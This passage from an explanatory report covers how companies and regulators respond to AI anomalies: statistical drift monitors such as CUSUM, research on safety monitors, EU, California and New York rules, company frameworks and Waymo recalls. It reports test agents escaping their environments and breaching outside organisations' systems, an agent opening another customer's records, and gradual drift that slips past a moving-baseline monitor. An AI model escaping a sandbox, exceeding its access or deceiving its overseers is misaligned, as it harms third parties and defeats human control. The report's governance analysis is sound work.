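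In this rule, L includes only the loss that a pause would prevent. L is small if the agent has already deleted the records and is doing nothing else, but large if it may be deleting more or if nobody can restore what it deletes. Companies have a reason to set L too low, because a pause costs them money while customers bear much of the damage. Pausing some systems is also dangerous. If a hospital switches off an agent that monitors patients' test results, it needs people ready to take over, or it has to include the missed results in C.

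These figures are rough, but a company can agree on them in advance so that an employee on the night shift can apply them without rethinking the whole question. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that process personal data, warns that monitoring becomes useless without a plan for how to react.

### An event that the assessment called impossible

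Suppose a company's assessment says that its AI agent can never open one customer's records while working for another, because the access controls prevent it. If a clerk then finds one case where the agent did so, that case is enough reason to reopen the assessment, without any statistical analysis. It couldn't have happened if the controls worked as described, so either they failed or the agent had a route they didn't cover.

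The gamma calculation doesn't help here, because an assumed rate of exactly zero stays zero regardless of the data, so somebody has to change the assumption. One event can't establish a new rate either, since one case in 200,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 36,000 to one in eight million. Waiting for a second case would narrow that range, but in the meantime the company would be running a risk that nobody had accepted. Other decisions, such as allowing the agent to work for competing firms, may depend on the same controls.

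The main uncertainty is whether the event happened. Logs can be wrong, and if the controls are sound, a mislabelled entry may be more likely than a breach. An employee should check the record quickly, and the company should decide on containment without waiting for the result. Because L is large when one customer's data may be open to another, the company should usually stop the agent under the pause rule, even if the record is doubtful. The urgency also depends on severity: an "impossible" formatting error can wait for the next scheduled review, but the O-ring erosion on the shuttle's second flight needed attention sooner.

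### No events, slow drift and repeated looks

A month without any serious action is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate is r per task, the probability of n clean tasks is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which sets the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate at 3 / n after n tasks with no events. For 200,000 clean tasks the limit is 1.5 per 100,000, so even a first month with no events would not have confirmed the company's assumed rate of 1.0 per 100,000. The company would have needed 300,000 clean tasks, or 600,000 if its monitor catches only half of events. The rule applies only to tasks like those already seen.

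Gradual changes are harder to notice because no single month looks alarming. A cumulative sum control chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, gives the standard one-sided formula:

S(t) = max{0, S(t−1) + Z(t) − μ − δ}

Z(t) is the latest observation, μ is its expected value, and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero and never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later deterioration. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

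The database company expects two serious actions a month. It can subtract three from each month's count, the expected two plus an allowance of one, and sound the alarm when the running total reaches five. Five months with 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4 events give running totals of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the alarm comes in the fifth month, although no month had more than five events. While the true average stays at two, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 16 years. If the average doubles to four, the chart takes about five months to detect the change. A rule that requires seven events in a single month has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about nine months to detect the same doubling.

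Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. For a version of CUSUM built on likelihood ratios, *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states that if the threshold h is the natural logarithm of γ, the average wait before a false alarm is at least γ observations. The company still has to choose γ based on how many needless investigations it can handle.

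Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. The 1.7 per cent probability of six or more events applies to a single check that the company planned beforehand. If it checks every month, the probability of at least one such result in a year is 18 per cent, even if nothing has changed. If it also tracks 20 kinds of event, each with an expected count of two, the probability that at least one of them reaches six in any given month is 28 per cent. Someone who searches the records until a number looks bad, and only then calculates how unlikely it was, will nearly always find a result that seems unlikely to be chance.

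Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often people check the data. They describe the evidence as the wealth of a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the long-established result that, if the claim is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1 / c. Raising an alarm only when her wealth reaches 20 dollars therefore limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent.

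This protection requires more evidence. If the bettor had decided beforehand to bet on a doubled rate, six events in the first month would have turned her dollar into $8.70. Even a bet on a tripled rate, the best choice in hindsight, would have yielded only about $13. Neither result would raise an alarm at a threshold of 20. A second month with six events would bring the first bet to about $75. The company should investigate without waiting for that second month, because investigating takes few resources. It doesn't have to correct the gamma estimate this way, provided that it includes the quiet months as well as the bad ones.

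### Tests of drift detection in models and agents

Counting confirmed harm is slow, so researchers look for earlier signs that a system is behaving differently. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring a deployed language model the way a factory monitors a production line. An operator would record a score for each interaction, such as whether the model refused a request, and use a method like CUSUM to detect a lasting change. Xie suggests that an alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature, but reports no experiments.

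*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for bad answers, though not for changes over months. A second model scored each step of an answer, and the monitor raised an alarm when a score fell below a threshold set using labelled examples. On mathematics problems, this simple rule flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate sequential tests caught more of them, but much later. On harmful material, the monitor caught nearly everything when the scoring model had been trained for that dataset, but under 80 per cent with a general safety classifier. Using the answering model's own confidence instead of a second model's scores cut detection from over 90 per cent to around 50 per cent, at a false-alarm rate near 30 per cent.

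The limits on false alarms in that last comparison ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. For the database company, even 5 per cent would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million tasks. The method's statistical guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples resemble the tasks the system handles in use, and an anomaly is often the first sign that they don't.

CUSUM has had mixed results on language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a learned version to find the point at which a model starts to make things up. It detected the change within 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments), compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate, but those delays exclude the cases it missed.

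*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini on two other models without adjusting it. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A threshold rule on another signal detected 11 and 16, respectively, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. The samples are small, but the results suggest that alarm settings tuned on one model may not work after a company replaces it.

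A monitor also has to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions should stay accurate if the patients become somewhat younger, but not if a new microbe makes children severely ill. Their method, WATCH, adjusts to mild changes in the patients and raises an alarm when it can't adjust or when the relation between patients and outcomes has changed. The researchers report that it performs better than earlier methods on real datasets. But it requires data on the true outcomes, which a hospital eventually learns and the operator of an AI agent may not.

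*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) reduces this need by combining a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. In a test on a model that classifies forest cover, relying on the predictions alone raised an alarm before the model's error rate had crossed the limit. The combined method avoided this mistake. Even a correct alarm may not show the cause. *CENTRY* (2026) notes that several recent monitors can detect that risk has exceeded a threshold but can't trace it to a dataset, a model or the hardware.

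The evidence on agents comes mostly from simulations. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index of drift with 12 measures, including which tools an agent uses and how often people have to correct it. In 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate fell from 87 to 51 per cent in systems that had drifted. Because the simulation supplied both the drift and the correct answers, these numbers don't show how often real agents drift.

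*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) separates the decision to investigate from the decision to contain. Its monitor compares an agent's recent written reasoning with an approved baseline. If the departure is moderate, the monitor sends a sample to a human reviewer. If the departure exceeds one and a half times the monitor's threshold, or nobody resolves it in time, the agent goes offline. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested this on 17 imaginary agents, with synthetic data in place of real reasoning. The monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the other ten, but the alterations were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold.

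Their finding about calibration is more useful. They first considered setting the threshold by comparing two halves of a 500-example baseline. In operation, however, the monitor compares the whole baseline with only 100 recent examples, and such a small sample varies more. The threshold was therefore too tight. About 90 per cent of the unaltered agents in the highest-risk group exceeded it, instead of the intended 5 per cent, so a company that acted on every alarm would have investigated nearly all of them.

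In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) examined what baseline to use when agents learn as they work. They simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. A chart that took its baseline from the latest 200 steps avoided most of these. The researchers then made one agent give useless replies increasingly often, up to 75 per cent of the time. When the agent reached that level within ten steps, the chart with the moving baseline showed the change clearly. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with it and the readings stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

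The researchers conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. A moving baseline automatically normalises deviance, so an organisation can keep a fixed chart from the original assessment beside the moving one. When readings fall outside the limits on only the fixed chart, a person still has to find out whether the agents have learned something or gone wrong.

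## What do laws and company frameworks require after an anomaly?

Most organisations that find an anomaly can decide for themselves whether to reopen the risk assessment. No AI law would have required the invented shop to reassess its refund agent after the $240 refund. Laws limit this freedom mainly for companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The model developers also make promises in their safety frameworks, and California can fine them for breaking those promises.

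The rules impose two separate duties on companies. One is to report an anomaly to an authority, and the other is to reassess whether the system is still safe enough to run. Some laws impose only the duty to report.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, describes this as a "continuous iterative process" that requires "regular systematic review and updating". The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt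 measures against them. It must also evaluate other risks that show up in monitoring data, which Article 72 requires it to collect once the system is on the market.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its monitoring data show that the software misreads certificates from several foreign universities and ranks their holders too low. The company did not predict this in its risk assessment, so Article 9 requires it to evaluate the new risk and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the article sets no deadline and names no event that forces an early review. A company that reviews its assessments every January could therefore leave a February finding unaddressed for eleven months and argue that its reviews were regular.

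Article 9's wording has another weakness, which is that the measures it requires are for risks the provider identified as known or foreseeable. Risks found through monitoring are listed separately and not expressly covered. This omission probably matters little, because a risk that monitoring has revealed is a known risk by the next review, and the article requires the residual risk from every hazard to be acceptable. But it makes the date of the next review more important. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If recruiters stopped reading the lower half of the ranking, the provider might have to warn them against it, but could not be expected to supervise their work.

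Article 73 sets deadlines, but only for serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The misread certificates would count if they led to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if someone has died, or two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, which must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days.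 A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

The provider then has to investigate without delay, which includes "a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". This duty to reassess covers the incident, but not necessarily the assumptions elsewhere in the file. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In the hiring example, the company could stop using the rankings at once, but it should tell the authority before it retrains the software, because retraining could destroy evidence.

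Companies have longer to prepare for these rules than they expected. When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

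### General-purpose models in the EU

Separate duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, reproduces the Code's safety chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming that only about five to 15 companies would fall under it.

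The Code has the most detailed reassessment rules of any instrument discussed here. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for much the same thing.

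A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools available to it have changed materially.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
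- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

Several of these would have helped in earlier cases. The shop's move into foreign markets was a change of use, and Boeing's redesign of MCAS was a change to the system. The fourth example also means that a developer has to consider a near miss at a rival if the two companies' models are alike. But a near miss counts only if it materially undermines the case for the model. The developer makes that judgment, and has a commercial interest in finding that it doesn't.

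An update requires a full new assessment. The signatory company identifies the risks again, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, though it may reuse any earlier work that still holds. If the risks are not acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company must finish all this before releasing a change it has planned to the model, but when the grounds for the update come from outside, as with an anomaly, it need only finish "within a reasonable amount of time". It must send the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it internally, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

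The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, in case nobody notices a trigger. Signatories can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks they have already assessed.

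Signatories review their safety framework separately, at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is becoming inadequate or that they are failing to follow it. Such grounds include serious incidents and near misses that probably indicate unacceptable risk. This review is closer to Argyris's double-loop learning, because the company examines the rules it used to approve the model. It covers every departure from the framework since the last review, and whether the framework suits the models the company expects to build over the next year.

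For serious incidents, the Code sets reporting deadlines that start when a signatory learns its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to require a report. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the response so far, but need not include the root cause. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution, with a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

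If a company learned on 1 March that its model had been involved in a serious breach, its first report would be due by 6 March and its updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolved the incident on 15 May, the final report would be due by 14 July. The AI Office could get a full explanation of the cause as late as 135 days after the company learned of the breach, although the company has to include what it knows in the updates.

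### California, New York and federal guidance

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sets stricter rules for large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

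The law lets companies decide most of what goes in their frameworks. A framework has to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates", but the law doesn't specify the criteria. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary promise to reassess after a near miss becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. The penalty also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

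California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
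- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

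Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If an agent broke into another company's network and copied its files without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably have nothing to report. When a developer does have to report an incident, the law requires a short description of it. The law doesn't require an investigation, a new risk assessment or a follow-up report, although the developer may amend its original report.

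From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the 72 hours start when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. The bill published by the New York State Senate replaced the whole article passed in 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version brought some key definitions into line with California's.

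The faster deadline applies to a similarly narrow group of events. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and says that theft of model weights or loss of control counts when it results in death or injury. New York opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January.

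New York's law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, and PolicyRisk lists follow-up reports after an incident among the requirements the office could add. Such a rule could oblige a developer to show what it had changed. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

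The US government's AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary and sets no penalties. It comes closer than the state laws to treating an anomaly as a reason to act, because it recommends that organisations have procedures for responding when they identify a previously unknown risk. It also recommends monitoring after deployment, periodic reviews with assigned roles, and a way to switch off systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. Each organisation decides how often to review and how quickly to respond.

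### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU Code. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it documents its justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are triggers if someone checks for them and has to act when they arise. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a model's risk because every agent built on it worked without internet access, one agent reaching the internet would invalidate the justification, even if it did no damage.

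OpenAI's framework makes this connection less firmly than the Code does. For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI promises to update the model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are more capable models, riskier uses and serious incidents. The list doesn't include near misses or incidents at other companies, although incidents at other companies are among the factors for reviewing the framework as a whole. The list is only illustrative, so OpenAI could still update a report after a near miss.

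OpenAI's regular check is also weaker than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" it. Under the Code, a company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have all stayed the same. OpenAI's version mentions only material changes in capabilities. If an agent became more willing to ignore instructions, or gained access to a payment system, its risk could rise while its capabilities stayed the same. OpenAI's general promise to update the report might then apply, but only if someone at the company had already recognised the problem, and a regular check is meant to catch problems that nobody has recognised.

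Some of this may be because the document is only a public summary. OpenAI must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, which may follow the Code more closely. As a signatory, OpenAI has also committed to the Code's own wording. But outsiders can read only the summary, and California penalizes companies for breaking the frameworks they have published.

After an incident, OpenAI's response teams contain it, look for the root cause and work on a lasting remedy. They hold a retrospective "if needed". The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, and its legal department oversees changes. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI publishes the reasons for them within 30 days. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which describes its own approach to severe risks and which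 it can rewrite.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely more on scheduled reviews. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, provides for a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause at that time. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a yearly review. Regular reviews can start without anyone admitting to a problem, but they work poorly for a finding that can't wait for the next one. The Code's triggers therefore matter more for these two companies than their own schedules do.

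The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies and listed published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### One anomaly under every rule

We can compare these rules by applying them to the invented example of the database company's AI agent. The agent opened one customer's records while working for another, which its assessment had described as impossible. Suppose that the agent runs on a frontier model from a large developer, and that nobody has misused the records.

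Articles 9 and 73 of the AI Act don't apply, because maintaining databases is not one of the Act's high-risk purposes. California and New York require nothing, because nobody died or was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the records contain personal data, data-protection law may require the company to report the breach, but the company could do that without reassessing the agent.

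Only the Code still applies, and it binds the model's developer, not the database company. The developer might not learn of the case, because the Code requires it to make reporting easy for customers, but customers don't have to report a near miss. If it does learn of the case, it must decide whether one breach at one customer materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The developer could reasonably blame the database company's access controls, and the company could just as reasonably blame the model, so each would have grounds not to reopen its own assessment.

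There are good reasons to base legal duties on harm. Courts and regulators can establish whether someone died more easily than whether an observation contradicted an assumption in a company's private file. Requiring companies to report every anomaly would also overwhelm the authorities. Nearly all of the database company's alarms were false, and a regulator receiving such alarms from hundreds of companies would soon suffer from alarm fatigue too.

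These arguments count against reporting every anomaly to the government, but not against requiring a company to reopen its own assessment when an anomaly contradicts it and to record what it decided. A regulator could ask for those records after an incident, or inspect a sample of them. ISO 14971 already takes much the same approach for medical devices. The Code partly does so by treating near misses as possible grounds for an update. It would go further if it required developers to reassess whenever an anomaly contradicted an assumption, even if they hadn't first judged the effect to be material.

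### Reports that arrive after the decisions

A periodic report can be accurate when written and badly out of date before the next one. If a problem arises at a random moment in a six-month cycle and nobody recognises it as a trigger, the next report is on average three months away. At 200,000 tasks a month, the database company's agent would complete 600,000 tasks in that time, or 1.2 million if the problem arose just after a report.

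California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, which should reduce the delay for models that a company uses but hasn't released. However, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. The requirement also applies to "any assessment", so a company that hasn't made a new one since an anomaly has no new finding to send.

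Incident deadlines are much shorter, but they start only when a company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement. The shop, for example, took two weeks to notice that its refund limit had failed. Poor monitoring therefore gives a company later deadlines, unless a regulator can show that the company should have known about the incident. The EU rules reduce this advantage by requiring companies to monitor their systems. California's incident rule has no similar requirement, but developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

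The public learns even less, and later. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's emergency office will publish anonymised annual totals from January 2027, and New York's new office will send state leaders a similar report from January 2028. In the EU, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Confidentiality encourages companies to report candidly and keeps details of unrepaired weaknesses from attackers. But a shop running an agent on a company's model may not learn of an incident that contradicts an assumption in the shop's own assessment. A short notice to business customers, without technical details, would solve much of this problem, but the incident provisions of the Code and the two state laws don't require one.

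### Research, testing and the Commission's inquiries

AI companies test their most capable models before release, when they know least about them. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. These breaches have led to a dispute over whether the AI Act covers pre-release tests.

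The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that leaves a simulation by accident fits neither description well, because its developer planned a laboratory test but the agent entered a real organisation's systems.

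The Code gives practical support to a narrow reading, because its main documents depend on a model being put on the market. Signatories write a model report before that point, and post-market monitoring starts only afterwards. A model that has never been on the market may therefore have no report to reopen. Other parts of the Code support the broader reading. Signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and they commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches they must report within five days. But the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, so it can't create legal duties for activities that the Act excludes. The answer may also depend on whether the model in the test, or a version of it, was already on the market.

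*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the office had requested information from both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied.

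The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might do so that month or in January (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission successfully pursued that argument, it could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

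If the argument succeeds, these two companies and other developers will have to assess the risks of a test before running it and reopen that assessment when an agent does something unexpected. If it fails, EU law will do little to regulate a model's risks until its developer decides to sell it, however much damage a test does elsewhere, and other laws, such as those on computer crime, would have to cover those risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from developing and using a model, so it covers internal work, but it requires such severe harm that neither of the summer's incidents is likely to have met it on the facts made public.

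OpenAI's framework is also limited here. For the risk that models get around oversight, it covers models the company has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. A company can close this gap without waiting for the Commission by giving each test environment its own risk assessment. The assessment would list the assumption that an agent can't leave the environment, and the company would revisit that assumption after even one escape.

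### The requirements side by side

| Instrument | What sets it off | Who must act | By when | What they must update or produce | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Regular review; new risks in monitoring data | Provider of a high-risk system | No fixed date | Risk assessment and safeguards | Provider; authorities on request |
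| EU AI Act, Article 73 (same start dates) | Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system | Report in 2, 10 or 15 days; investigate without delay | Incident report, risk assessment of the incident, corrective action | National authority, which informs the Commission |
| EU Code, model report | Grounds to think the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined, including near misses; six-month check | Signatory | "Reasonable" time; before release for planned changes; otherwise every six months, with exceptions | Full risk assessment and model report | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
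| EU Code, framework review | Doubts about the framework or adherence to it; yearly check | Signatory | At least every 12 months | Safety framework | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| EU Code, incidents | Serious incident | Signatory | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Incident reports and root cause analysis | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
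| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident; yearly framework review | Frontier developers; large ones for the review | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; review every year | Incident report; framework where appropriate | State emergency office or another authority; public for the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Incident report; rules may add follow-ups | State authorities |
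| NIST framework (voluntary) | Previously unknown risk; periodic review | Any organisation that adopts it | The organisation decides | Risk response and monitoring plans | The organisation decides, with advice to inform affected people of incidents |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Basis for accepting the risk materially undermined; six-month and yearly checks | OpenAI | No fixed date after an anomaly; decision on updating every six months | Model report; framework | AI Office; boards and public for material framework changes |
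| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Calendar | Anthropic | Every three to six months | Risk report | Public |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Calendar | Google DeepMind | At least once a year | Risk domains and capability levels | Public |

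## How are AI products in public use reassessed?

The EU's duties for high-risk AI will not apply for another year, but older laws on cars and medical devices already let regulators restrict some AI products. In November 2026, for example, a regulator restricted freeway driving by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo had restricted its own freeway driving in April and again in May.

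### Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo described the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

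On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found the causes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The April measures seem to have dealt with missed signs at planned closures, but the cars in May entered the construction lanes for different reasons.

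Waymo's Safety Board asked for more data on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo owned all 3,871 affected vehicles and could update them itself, so nobody had to bring a car back. In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. By 2 July it could specify that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Freeway driving had begun to resume on 25 June, 37 days after the May restriction. The report lists the changes but includes no test results to show that they worked.

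They didn't work well enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the later recall papers, that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three cars drove into a coned-off closure a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The recall papers date this to 9 November, but *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives 5 November for what appears to be the same event. If the later date is right, the update failed to prevent another incident.

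Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, restricting its deployment and testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

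The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). News of the pause came on 17 November, six days after the order. Waymo continued city-street rides, as well as freeway tests with a trained specialist at the wheel.

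Waymo restricted freeway driving in May within a day of seven entries, but in the autumn it kept driving through eight incidents in just over five weeks. The autumn incidents were more spread out, which may have made each look isolated, and a Waymo spokesperson called them "largely isolated incidents". But the assessment behind the June restart had assumed that the new software would handle closures. The first autumn entry was evidence against that assumption, so Waymo had more reason to stop than in April, when it had not yet tried a remedy.

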